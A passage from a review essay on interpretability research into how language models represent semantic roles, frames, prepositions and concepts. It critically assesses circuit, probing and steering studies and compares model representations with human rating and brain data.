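These percentages are shares of the attribution within the circuit, not within the whole model. The finished circuits had only 31 to 36 components, so any 20 of them would have 56% to 65% of the attribution if it were spread evenly. The largest Pythia has 128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward networks, so a circuit includes almost a quarter of its components. The smallest Pythia has only 30 components. The circuits are fairly compact, but much less than "92% in 20 components" makes them sound.

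Faithfulness is a more informative measure. It compares the model's accuracy when only the circuit's connections are active with its normal accuracy:

faithfulness = (circuit accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (full accuracy − baseline accuracy)

The baseline is the model with none of the connections active. At the end of training, faithfulness was about 0.64 for Instrument and 0.78 for Location, so each circuit preserved most of the behaviour. A random set of 200 connections would make a useful comparison.

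Circuit analysis does not always find a compact mechanism. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports one for sentences such as "Which book did she read?", where "which book" is the object of the later verb "read". Activation patching found no unified mechanism for words such as "ever", which normally need a negative or a question.

Aljaafari and colleagues also compared circuits across models. They took the 30 strongest components from each model and divided the number on both lists by the number on either:

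| Models | Shared components | Shared connections |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M and 410M | 24% | 11% |
| Pythia 14M and 1B | 29% | 12% |
| Pythia 410M and 1B | 42% | 17% |
| Pythia 1B and Llama 1B | 51% | 14% |

They conclude that larger models reuse similar components and connect them differently. This is hard to accept for attention heads, because the comparison appears to match components by position, such as head 2 of layer 12. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 2 need not do the same job in two models. Feed-forward networks could also produce much of the overlap. Pythia 1B and Llama 1B both have 16 layers, each with one feed-forward network. If all 16 networks appear on both lists, they alone give an overlap of 16 out of 44, or 36%. The circuit for Path has 18 components but only two attention heads, which suggests that feed-forward networks make up a large part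 of the lists.

Within one model, the circuits for different roles had little overlap, which the researchers take as evidence for separate mechanisms. Yet in the largest Pythia model, seven of the eight circuits include the same head in layer 14. Testing whether the Goal circuit can also predict Sources could settle how separate the mechanisms are. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) uses this kind of test, called cross-task faithfulness, in addition to measuring overlap.

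### When the circuits form

The size and density of the circuits changed smoothly over most of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, so Aljaafari and colleagues infer that the circuits emerge gradually. They also searched for a sudden change by fitting two straight lines to the share of attribution in the top components. The 95% interval for the breakpoint was very wide. For Time, it ran from step 128 to step 114,000.

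The smooth curves are better evidence than the wide intervals, because noisy measurements or gaps between the saved copies could also make the intervals wide. For Instrument, the estimated breaking point of 50,000 lies outside its interval of 128 to 10,000.

Faithfulness was much less steady than structure. For Beneficiary, it rose sharply at step 50,000, fell and partly recovered. The researchers suggest that a model can have a circuit in place before relying on it. Results from the smallest Pythia support this. Its circuits for Location, Goal and Time had settled by step 512, but the model came to depend on them only at steps 1,000, 5,000 and 71,000 respectively. The largest Pythia, however, depended on the circuits for six of the eight roles before their structure settled. For example, it depended on the Instrument circuit by step 32, but the circuit's structure settled at step 128. For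 Time, the steps were 512 and 5,000. A model at step 32 has barely begun to learn which words are common, so it is doubtful that a result this early concerns roles.

### What the preposition gives away

A larger problem for frame theory is that a model may be able to predict the right word from the preposition alone. One example prompt is "The driver sent the wall about the", and the expected answer is "plan". The prompt is nonsensical, but "plan" often follows "about the", and a model could learn this without any information about sending.

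Aljaafari and colleagues tried to rule out such shortcuts with paraphrases. They replaced "in the" with "at the" or "near the", and "with the" with "using the" or "by the", and kept only the prompts for which the model still predicted the same word. Faithfulness rose by 0.02 for Instrument and fell by 0.05 for Location, so the circuits do not depend on a particular preposition. But each paraphrase contains another word that indicates the role, so the result does not show that the model infers the role from the event. Running the circuits on fragments such as "the package with the" would help test this, because the fragments have no verb that could explain any success.

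In both prompts, the courier is the agent and the package is the thing delivered. The experiment therefore tests the choice between a destination and a tool, not the distinction between the agent and the thing delivered.

Keeping the preposition constant removes part of the problem. After "The man watched the woman with the", the next word could be a tool for watching, such as "telescope", or something that belongs to the woman, such as "hat". Arnold and Gröbner (2025), in *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models*, studied ambiguous "with" phrases like this one in Google's Gemma 2. The model preferred tools, at a ratio they report as 3:4, presumably meaning three times out of four. They translated the outputs of its attention heads into scores for possible next words and found one head that consistently favoured tools. By scaling activations, they could steer the model towards either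 reading.

This is direct evidence that a component influences the choice between two interpretations. But a head that promotes words for tools, whether or not the tool suits the verb, could have the same effect. A sharper experiment would compare "The courier cut the rope with the" and "The courier left the house with the". Both prompts end in "with the", but the earlier words make a tool the likely continuation in the first and a companion in the second. If an Instrument circuit represents the role, it should affect the model's prediction for the first prompt but not the second.

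### "In", "on" and image schemas

The choice of a preposition can depend on background knowledge. Cognitive linguists trace many uses of "in" and "on" to image schemas, simple patterns that people learn in infancy from seeing, moving and handling things. *Exploring Spatial Schema Intuitions in Large Language and Vision Models* (Wicke and Wachowiak, 2024) gives the example of Support, which children learn from tables and chairs that hold things up. Speakers reuse this schema for abstract matters when they talk about supporting a friend. They use another schema, Verticality, when they say that they feel down or that somebody ranks high.

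Wicke and Wachowiak repeated three psychological experiments with language models. In one, people had rated phrases containing "on" from 1 to 7 for their relation to five schemas (Support, Pressure, Constraint, Covering and Visibility). The largest models' ratings often had a moderate (above 0.4) or strong (above 0.7) rank correlation with people's ratings. Correlations were often low for smaller models and for models not trained to follow instructions. The models also tended to choose 1 or 7, while people used more of the scale. Text alone evidently provides much information about these schemas, but the ratings do not show where a model stores this information or whether it uses it when choosing a preposition.

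Proietti, Alishahi and colleagues (2026) address the second question with circuit analysis in *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Cognitive Linguistics*. They start from the classic assumption that "in" expresses the schema of Containment and "on" the schema of Surface, and investigate whether Llama 3.2 1B has specialised mechanisms for choosing between the two words. The model has to predict a stranded preposition (one separated from its noun) in simple clauses with the verb "be", such as "the box that the coin is in". This word order gives the model both nouns before it predicts the preposition. In "the coin is in the box", a left-to-right model would have to predict "in" before it had any information about the box.

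A mechanism that favours "in" for boxes and "on" for tables is weak evidence for the theory, because the model could learn these pairings from the many texts that contain "in the box" and "on the table". A noun that takes both prepositions is more informative. A coin can be in a box or on it, and closing the lid hides only the coin in the box. Researchers could replace the part of a hidden state that distinguishes "in" from "on" and then ask the model whether the coin is still visible once the lid is closed. If the answer changes, the model has connected the preposition to what containers do.

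Other languages offer a second test, because even closely related ones divide up space differently. English uses "on" for both a cup on a table and a picture on a wall, while German uses "auf" for the cup and "an" for the picture. If a multilingual model represents the spatial relation and not just the word, its hidden states for the two English sentences should differ in roughly the way the German ones do. Such a difference would also fit the ratings of "on", which already suggest that one English preposition can involve several schemas.

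### How a model retrieves a fact

The method and hypothesis of the experiments on moral frames came from earlier work on facts. In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the name of a prompt's subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", then restored one hidden state at a time and noted which ones brought back the right answer.

This work led to a three-step account, which *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models* summarises. In the early layers, feed-forward networks add information about the subject to the hidden state of the last token in its name. From the middle layers onwards, attention passes information from there to the last token of the prompt, and the model produces the answer from that token's hidden state. The last token of the name is a natural place to gather facts because attention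 works only from left to right. At "Michael", the model cannot yet distinguish Michael Jordan from Michael Jackson.

A feed-forward network can work like a key-value memory. Its first layer detects a pattern in the hidden state, such as the name of a building, and its second layer adds information associated with that pattern. This resembles the encyclopaedic view of meaning, since a name gives access to many facts and the rest of the prompt selects one.

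Later results complicate this account. Zhang and Nanda's comparison suggests that the noise can exaggerate how concentrated a fact is in a few layers. The last step, extracting the answer, also varies between models. In left-to-right models trained on English it relies mainly on attention, but in multilingual models feed-forward networks also contribute.

The account also does not transfer neatly from names to concepts. In *The Mechanics of Conceptual Interpretation in GPT Models*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2024) gave models dictionary definitions and had them supply the word, such as "service" for "work done by one person or group that benefits another". They found no single step that mapped a definition to its word. Feed-forward networks responded to particular words in the definition, while attention and the hidden states combined information from a wider context, with the last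 token and the top layers playing a large part.

A related question is how simply a model gets from a subject to a fact about it. Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one linear map could replace this computation for a whole relation:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here, s is the hidden state of the subject, o is the state from which the model produces the answer, and the same W and b have to work for every subject. For the relation between countries and their capitals, one map would have to take France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo. Such a map worked well for some relations, but for many others it did not reproduce the model's correct answers.

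A linear map fits poorly when two values interact, as they do in Barsalou's constraints. Doubling a cyclist's speed from 10 to 20 kilometres an hour saves one hour on a 20-kilometre trip and ten hours on a 200-kilometre one, but a linear map from distance and speed to duration would subtract the same number of hours from both. If the model stored the logarithms of all three, however, a linear map would be exact, because the logarithm of duration is the logarithm of distance minus the logarithm of speed. A failed linear map is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the relation.

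Facts about a subject also differ from roles in a sentence. A model can learn the location of the Eiffel Tower during training, but when only the prompt says that Carla bought a computer from Sally, the model has to assign the roles of buyer and seller as it processes the text. Work on factual recall supports the idea that a word gives access to stored knowledge, but it does not show how a model fills the slots of a frame.

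### Strict fathers and nurturing parents

Some frames organise many more opinions than the frame of a sale does. Lakoff argued that people think of the nation as a family and that their politics depend on their ideal of a parent. Authority means discipline and moral order in the "strict father" frame, and care and guidance in the "nurturing parent" frame. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models*, Asghari and Nenno looked for both frames.

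They first checked whether models could write texts that evoke ten such frames. Human annotators judged that about 90% of GPT-4's texts evoked the intended frame, compared with 55% for the weakest model, Vicuna 7B. They also tested whether models could recognise the frames. Llama 3 70B gave high strict-father scores to all 16 strict-father texts and high nurturing-parent scores to all 20 nurturing-parent texts. The older Llama 2 7B gave high strict-father scores to 13 of the 20 nurturing-parent texts.

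Asghari and Nenno ran causal tracing on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. When the prompt named the "strict father" frame and ended with "misbehavior is met with", the model continued with punishment and discipline. For the nurturing parent, it continued with empathy and understanding. Asghari and Nenno then added noise to the name of the frame and restored one hidden state at a time. The right answer returned when they restored the state at the last token of the name in the early layers or at the last token of the prompt in the later ones, as in the work on facts.

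This shows that the model retrieves something relevant from the frame's name. But "strict" is associated with punishment whether or not a father is involved, and a prompt about a strict teacher might well produce the same results. The result at the end of the prompt is also ambiguous, because a hidden state that late may contain little more than the answer "punishment".

Next they trained probes on layer 17, one of the first layers where restoring the last token of the prompt brought the answer back. The probes read stories that evoke a frame without naming it, and had to distinguish them from stories that evoke neither frame. To keep them simple, the researchers limited each probe to five of the hidden state's 4,096 numbers, and then to one. These are the F1 scores on texts the probes had not seen:

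| Frame | Five numbers | One number |
|---|---|---|
| Strict father | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Nurturing parent | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Each group had only about 39 texts, and the researchers held back 20% for testing, leaving about 16 test texts per frame. Scores of 0.94, 0.88 and 0.81 would then mean roughly one, two and three mistakes. With 15 out of 16 right, the 95% interval for the true accuracy runs from about 70% to almost 100%.

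Vocabulary is a more serious problem. Asghari and Nenno removed "strict" and "nurturing" from the stories, but "father" was among the most frequent words in all the strict-father texts and "discipline" in 22 of them. In the nurturing-parent texts, the most frequent words included "children", "parent" and "love". Asghari and Nenno acknowledge that the probes may rely on such words. The comparison stories came from other frames, about subjects such as the control of nature or the spread of information, and probably mentioned parents much less often. A probe could therefore score well just by detecting the topic of family. GPT-4 wrote about 20 extra stories for each frame, so its style may have been another clue. Training a single probe to separate strict fathers from nurturing ones, with stories by the same model on both sides, would remove most of these clues.

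Because a single number succeeds, Asghari and Nenno suggest that the elements of each frame reinforce one another, but a number that responds to parents and children would do equally well. They did not test the effect of changing the number, although they propose strengthening or weakening frames as future work. Lakoff's theory predicts that if the number represents the strict-father frame, raising it should affect the model's answers about crime or welfare as well as those about misbehaving children. The model should just mention families more often if the number represents family as a topic.

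### Three findings about roles

The evidence so far on participant roles seems contradictory. Probes can read roles from hidden states, but Denning and colleagues found that the overall similarity of sentence vectors hardly reflects who did what to whom. Circuits of a few dozen components account for much of a model's choice between roles.

The repaired toy model, in which a small third number marks the Buyer, shows how all three can be true. That number barely affects the cosine because it barely moves the vector, but a probe with a large weight on it can easily read the role. A component of the model could apply the same weight to help predict whether the next word is "Carla" or "Sally". Training can produce components that amplify a small difference in this way if doing so improves the model's predictions.

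The BERT head that attended to the giver in most sentence structures may be a real case of this. The methods also examine different tokens. Denning and colleagues took most of their vectors from the full stop, where the model has little need for information about the roles, while the circuit experiments look at the token just before the model has to name a participant.

Two findings about model size also appear to conflict but can both be true. Griffiths and Musolesi found that disabling the neurons for Agents did less damage in larger models, and concluded that role information becomes more distributed as models grow. Aljaafari and colleagues found circuits of similar size in models with 410 million and one billion parameters. A single feed-forward network contains thousands of neurons, so a circuit can involve few components while the information is spread over many neurons within them.

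This explanation makes the findings compatible, but they may not concern the same information. The probes identified roles such as Buyer and Agent, the similarity study compared givers with receivers, and the circuits distinguished destinations, tools and other roles marked by prepositions. To connect the findings, researchers would need to apply all three methods to the same model and the same sentences, such as sentences about giving followed by "so the person who now has the milk is the". They could train a probe to identify the giver in some grammatical structures, then shift the model's hidden states along the direction the probe finds. If the model uses that direction to represent the giver, the shift should reverse its answer in new structures too, while equally large shifts in other directions should not. If the answer changes only in the structures used for training, the probe has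 probably detected something about their grammar rather than the giver role.

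## Comparison with human conceptual knowledge

Cognitive linguists proposed frames to explain what people know, so it also matters whether a model's knowledge resembles people's. Researchers test this by comparing models with people who have rated words, listed the properties of things or judged which things are alike. Some measure the model's hidden states. Others prompt the model to do the same task as the participants, so its answers also depend on how it handles instructions, numbers and lists. Models agree with people on broad categories and many rating scales, but much less on which members of a category are typical and what comes to mind for an abstract word.

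### 360 words on 32 scales

In the 1950s, psychologists had people rate words on scales such as soft–hard and fast–slow. Three underlying contrasts (good or bad, strong or weak, active or passive) explained most of the variation in the ratings. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) looked for the same pattern in hidden states. Their human data came from a survey of 1,750 Americans covering 360 words and 32 scales, with about 24 ratings per word on each scale.

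They gave Llama models four prompts for each word, such as "Tell me about" followed by the word, and averaged the hidden states at one layer. To find a direction for each scale, they did the same with ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "terrible":

axis = average over the ten pairs of (h_positive − h_negative)

A word's rating is then its projection, or how far its vector extends along an axis. Unlike the mapping by Chronis and colleagues, which was fitted to property norms, these axes used no human ratings. The projections still correlated with the survey on every scale, with correlations ranging from just above 0.3 to more than 0.8. Two Qwen models gave similar results.

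Two axes also usually pointed in similar directions if people's ratings on the corresponding scales tended to rise together. Three components explained over 70% of the variation in the words' projections. For the axes themselves, three components explained more than 45% of the variation in the model with three billion parameters and more than 33% in the one with 70 billion, compared with about 9% for 32 unrelated axes. Together, the three components covered much the same space as the human ones, but only the good–bad component closely matched its human counterpart.

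In a precursor to this work, *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 with human ratings of 301 words on 28 scales. They used only the tokens' initial vectors, so some of the agreement does not depend on context. A transformation that removes much of the overlap between directions lowered the average correlation by about 20%, which suggests that the overlap contains information about meaning.

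The scales measure what a word suggests, such as softness or danger, not how things are related in a situation. "Buyer" and "seller" could have the same rating on all 32 scales, so a model could match people perfectly on this test without representing who pays whom.

### Making a piano softer

Kozlowski and Boutyline also tested whether the model uses these directions. They prompted it to choose between two opposites for each word, such as whether it associates "piano" more with "soft" or "hard". Then they repeated the prompt and shifted the word's hidden state along a different axis:

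w′ = w + α‖w‖f

Here w is the hidden state and f is the axis, scaled to a length of 1. They set α to 0.33, so the shift was a third of the hidden state's length. They shifted the hidden state only at the word's tokens, so the answer could change only if the model used the shifted state later in the prompt.

In one example, shifting the word "piano" towards "beautiful" makes the model more likely to call the piano soft. Across all pairs of axes, the effect grew with the cosine similarity between the two axes. The larger model's response was roughly a tenth of the smaller model's, even on the axis along which the word was shifted.

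Part of this result is expected from the geometry. If the hidden state has a length of 10, the shift adds 3.3 along "beautiful". If the cosine between "beautiful" and "soft" is 0.3, the same shift also adds about 1 along "soft". Unlike the correlations alone, the experiment provides evidence that the model's answers depend on these directions.

Barsalou's constraints require relations between properties that depend on the noun. Being faster makes a journey shorter, for example, but not a car. The shift from "beautiful" to "soft", however, differs only in magnitude between a piano, an army and a knife. To test for constraints, researchers could steer many nouns towards "fast" and compare the effect on "short" for each noun with people's judgements. An effect that appeared for journeys but not for cars would be hard to explain by topical association.

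### Robins, penguins and compression

Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Fillmore used typical cases to explain words such as "breakfast", so a model with human-like frames should also distinguish typical members of a category from unusual ones. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with three psychological datasets from the 1970s, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

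They first clustered the items' vectors and compared the clusters with the human categories. On their measure, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models' fixed initial vectors averaged about 0.45, and the best hidden layers reached about 0.55. The larger version of BERT, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60. Word2Vec also came close to the best scores of recent models, although it ignores word order. Recovering broad categories such as furniture and birds therefore does not seem to require anything as structured as a frame. But the choice of vectors may matter. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), vectors from Llama 3 70B matched category structure more clearly than fixed word vectors did.

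Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated it with people's typicality ratings. With the models' initial vectors, the correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most left-to-right models. Correlations were generally even weaker in the layers that best separated the categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that the models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss their internal structure.

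As with roles, a low cosine is weak evidence that the information is missing. Kozlowski and Boutyline obtained much higher correlations, including from models in the same Llama family, by measuring along one chosen direction at a time. A fairer test of typicality would be to find a direction from unusual to typical members in some categories, then test it on other categories.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress concepts more than people do. They score a set of clusters with

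L = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the number of bits of information that an item's cluster gives about which item it is. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its cluster. With β set to 1, clusters made from the models' vectors always had lower, and therefore better, scores than the human categories. Shani and colleagues suggest that people keep less compact categories because these help with flexible reasoning.

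But the clustering method, k-means, looks for the clusters with the least distortion, which gives it an advantage on this measure. Suppose a model places four animals on a line, with the robin at 0, the bat at 1, the penguin at 4 and the seal at 5:

| Clusters | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and bat; penguin and seal | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Robin and penguin; bat and seal | 1 | 4 | 5 |

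The human categories in the second row, birds and mammals, score worse only because the model's line has flying animals at one end and swimmers at the other. Human categories would have a similar disadvantage in any space that does not match them perfectly, whether or not people compress less. A fair comparison of compression would also need vectors for people's concepts, for instance from their similarity judgements.

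### Dog, cat and leash

Frame theory also predicts that things belong together when they have roles in the same situation. A dog and a leash are different kinds of thing, but both have a role in walking a dog. Psychologists call this link thematic. They call the link between a dog and a cat taxonomic, because the two are the same kind of thing, even if they don't appear in the same situation. According to *Semantic Relatedness and Taxonomic Word Embeddings* (2020), things are thematically related when they occur in the same event and perform complementary roles, which is close to Fillmore's idea of a frame. The paper argues that language models have to learn thematic relations because these relations help to predict the next word.

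Predicting words also rewards similarity of kind. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) describes taxonomic similarity in terms of substitution, and "cat" can replace "dog" in many sentences where "leash" cannot. Some popular tests mix similarity of kind with relatedness. WordSim-353, for example, also gives a model credit for linking words that merely share contexts, so a high score doesn't show whether the model groups things by situation or by kind. SimLex-999 isolates similarity of kind.

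*Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) tests whether small models place a word closer to words of the same kind or to its thematic partners. For example, the test compares the vector for "dog" with those for "cat" (same kind), "bone" (thematic partner) and an unrelated word, and counts only "cat" as correct. A frame theorist would not consider "bone" a mistake, because a model that ranks it closest has grouped the words by situation.

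*Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) compares each layer of a language model with human similarity judgements. In the study, 1,322 people judged which of two terms was more similar to a third, with at least 17 judgements for each set of three. The majority choices for 2,539 sets serve as the standard. In some sets, one option is the same kind of thing as the third term and the other belongs to the same situation. Analysing these sets separately would show which grouping people prefer and whether the model's preference changes from layer to layer.

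In *Do Vision Models Encode Object-Level Semantic Relatedness?*, a version of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, scored 90.7% on taxonomic pairs and 77.8% on thematic ones. On a second collection, which included thematic pairs suggested by a language model, it scored 74.0% on taxonomic pairs and 81.8% on thematic ones, so which relation scores higher can depend on the choice of examples. The paper suggests that these thematic pairs may have been easier for CLIP because they were more conventional in language.

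It can also depend on how much weight a comparison gives to each kind of information. Suppose three numbers record whether a thing is an animal, whether it is equipment and whether it belongs to walking a dog:

| | Dog | Cat | Leash | Cosine of dog and cat | Cosine of dog and leash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 1) | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Third number × 4 | (2, 0, 4) | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 4) | 0.45 | 0.80 |

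Both rows contain the same information, so a model in which dogs have a higher cosine similarity to cats than to leashes may still connect dogs with leashes. Grouping dogs with leashes would not establish a frame either, because topical association would produce the same grouping. A frame must include the fact that the person holds the leash and the dog wears it.

### Three tasks and thirty concepts

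If people draw on one body of knowledge about a thing, different tasks should reveal a similar structure. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They used three tasks:

1. Belgian students had listed properties of each thing in Dutch, and other people had checked which properties applied to which things.
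2. Eighteen American workers chose which of two things was more similar to a third.
3. Ten American workers rated the similarity of every pair from 1 to 7.

For each task, Suresh and colleagues placed the 30 concepts on a three-dimensional map. They rotated and rescaled one map to fit another and calculated how much of the variation the two shared. The human maps from lists and choices shared 96% of their variation, those from lists and ratings 84%, and those from choices and ratings 72%, despite the differences in language and population.

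They gave GPT-3 the same tasks by prompting. The table shows how much of the variation in each human map its answers explained, in per cent:

| GPT-3's task | Human lists | Human choices | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89 | 78 | 89 |
| Choices | 82 | 80 | 69 |
| Ratings | 32 | 14 | 51 |

GPT-3's maps also agreed less with one another than the human maps did. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people have a stable core of conceptual knowledge, while a model computes a word's meaning from its context and may have no such core.

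The figures support a narrower conclusion, that most of GPT-3's incoherence came from its ratings. Its lists and choices shared 72% of their variation, as much as the least similar pair of human maps, so GPT-3 may just have been bad at using a seven-point scale. The human agreement may also be easier to achieve than it looks, since any task that separates tools from reptiles will produce roughly the same two groups. Comparing the maps within each group would be a more demanding test. A model's initial vectors also provide a context-free starting point, and Kozlowski and colleagues found that these already agree with human ratings to some extent.

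GPT-3 is several generations old, and a limited search found no repetition of the three tasks on newer models. Later models rate words much better, so the 2023 result should not be assumed to apply to them. But how human they appear still depends heavily on the type of task.

### What comes to mind for "art"

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared two such tasks on 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In the first, a model lists associations for an abstract word. For "art", a person might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. In the second, the model rates how strongly a word relates to a dimension such as colour, emotion or time.

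For the listing task, they repeated two studies with human participants. A language model sorted the properties into categories such as sensory and motor experience, inner states and emotion, social content, and verbal association. Chlapanis and colleagues then correlated the models' share of each category with the human share across words. Their human benchmark is the correlation expected between two groups of people:

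| Task | Words | Best model | Between groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing, first study | 293 | 0.37 | about 0.97 |
| Listing, second study | 236 | 0.33 | about 0.91 |
| Rating on 14 dimensions | 751 | 0.76 | about 0.89 |

The models listed more verbal associations and fewer inner states than people did. They resembled one another more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably closer to people. But larger models did better in the rating task. Chlapanis and colleagues infer that models can recognise the dimensions when a prompt names them, but that models answering freely do not draw on them as people do.

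How the properties were sorted does not explain the gap, since the average correlation rose by only 0.014 when people re-sorted the answers of three models. The comparison with the human benchmark is not entirely fair, because the benchmark compares averages over groups of people, whereas ten answers from one model may be closer to one person answering ten times. A single person would presumably also correlate with the group at well below 0.97. The languages also differed, with participants in the first study answering in German and the models in English.

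The result is also weaker evidence about frames than about the role of experience in concepts. Divorce is essential background to alimony, even if a person who says "divorce" in response to "alimony" may seem to be making only a verbal association.

Chlapanis and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the dimensions inside two Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters. They gave the models prompts that asked for properties and recorded the sparse features just before the answer. For most dimensions, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with human ratings. Some features matched human ratings better than the model's own ratings did. They also found matching features for the sensory dimensions, on which the prompted models were weakest.

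Picking the best of many features inflates such correlations, but with 751 words, chance alone is unlikely to produce a correlation of 0.6. A more likely problem is that one broad property could explain several matches. Physical objects tend to have a colour, a shape and a texture, so a feature that responds to words for physical objects in general would correlate with all three. Many of the features did respond to words outside their dimension.

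Chlapanis and colleagues also fixed features at a high value in the smaller model. This raised the share of social properties in the model's lists by 14.7 points and the share of inner states by 9.4 points. They treat this only as a check on what the features stand for, because forcing a feature on does not show how the model normally uses it.

### Ratings, stories and brains

Both a model's hidden states and its prompted answers can be compared with human data other than ratings, such as brain activity. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) tested whether models' ratings of words explain brain activity as well as human ratings do. Twenty people and five models (GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) rated 766 nouns and verbs from eight stories told in Mandarin. They rated each word without its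 context on ten dimensions, including perception, space, animacy, emotion and socialness.

Hong and colleagues used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, to record one speaker telling the stories and 22 people listening to them. They estimated how the speaker's brain activity varied with the ratings and used the estimates to predict the listeners' activity. Overall, ratings from people and from all five models predicted the listeners' activity about equally well, and better than random ratings did.

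The relations between the dimensions were less alike in models and people. Representational similarity analysis showed that the later GPT models organised the ten dimensions in a more human-like way than GPT-3.5 did. The patterns of brain activity that each dimension predicted differed most between models and people for animacy. They overlapped least for emotion, and this overlap did not improve from the weakest model to the strongest. Hong and colleagues conclude that models only partly capture dimensions tied to agency, feelings and social life.

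Their measure of overlap complicates the result for emotion:

overlap = variation explained by human ratings / variation explained by human and model ratings together

If a model's ratings improve the prediction of listeners' brain activity, they overlap little with the human ratings. The models' emotion ratings did improve it, so they contained information relevant to human brain activity that the human ratings lacked. The method may have favoured the models' ratings, because Hong and colleagues combined all ten human dimensions into one estimate of the speaker's activity but added the model's dimension separately. Adding the human emotion ratings separately too would show how much of the gain is due to this difference.

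The study also cannot show how the models represent the words, since it used their answers and not their hidden states. The ratings do not depend on context, so "left" would have the same value whether a character walks out of a bank or resigns from it.

### Would a body make the difference?

The most common explanation for such differences is that models have no bodies. According to grounded cognition, concepts get their meaning partly from perception and action. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* adds that a person's situation and regularities in the environment, such as gravity, also shape concepts. *Language writ large* argues that models lack the sensorimotor grounding that lets people connect words to things in the world. It suggests that patterns in language at a very large scale may explain why the models' output is still so coherent.

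The argument matters for frame theory because many of the theory's proponents hold similar views. Langacker, for example, based the concept of space on bodily experience, and Barsalou later argued that understanding a concept involves simulating experiences of it.

If bodily experience matters, models should do worst on properties that people learn through their senses and movements. Xu and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They prompted models to rate words and compared the results with two large sets of human ratings. The Glasgow norms cover 5,500 words on nine scales, and the Lancaster norms cover 40,000 words, rated by how strongly people experience them through different senses and parts of the body. According to Chlapanis and colleagues' summary, the models' ratings agreed strongly with human ones on dimensions unrelated to the senses and movement,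 and less on sensory and motor ones. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see this as a way to distinguish what people learn about concepts through language from what they learn through other experience.

Some of the shortfall may reflect difficulty with the rating task rather than gaps in conceptual knowledge. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes work by Wu and colleagues in which fine-tuning on some of the Lancaster ratings substantially improved a model's performance. Fine-tuning does not give a model a sense of smell, so the improvement must have come from the text it had already learned from and the example ratings. The sensory features in Gemma also suggest that models can learn sensory knowledge from text, but Gemma 3 models of those sizes were trained on images too, so text alone may not explain these features.

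Text contains a good deal of information about perception. Chlapanis and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, which found that models trained on text recover some of the relations between colours. Images can add more, but they help with some concepts more than others. A picture of a concert hall, for example, shows the stage and the seats but not the awe someone in the audience feels. Chlapanis and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Pezzelle and colleagues, in which training on images brought a model closer to people on pairs of concrete words but made little difference for abstract ones.

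Chlapanis and colleagues doubt that training on more text will close the gap in free listing, because predicting words encourages verbal associations. This is plausible for the models they tested, but later training also teaches a model to write helpful lists, which could favour definitions over feelings. Asking the same model to answer as a dictionary, a diarist and a participant in a psychology experiment would help to distinguish what it knows from how it tends to answer.

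*Symbols and grounding in large language models* says that researchers still disagree about how much human concepts depend on grounding. It recommends testing whether models with and without grounding differ measurably on the concepts where grounding should matter. For frames, such a test could compare two models that differ only in whether they learned from images. Images should help less with questions about who owns a computer after a sale than with questions about what happens to a coin when someone tips its box, because ownership is hard to see in a picture. If images helped equally with both, better general training would be a more likely explanation than grounding.
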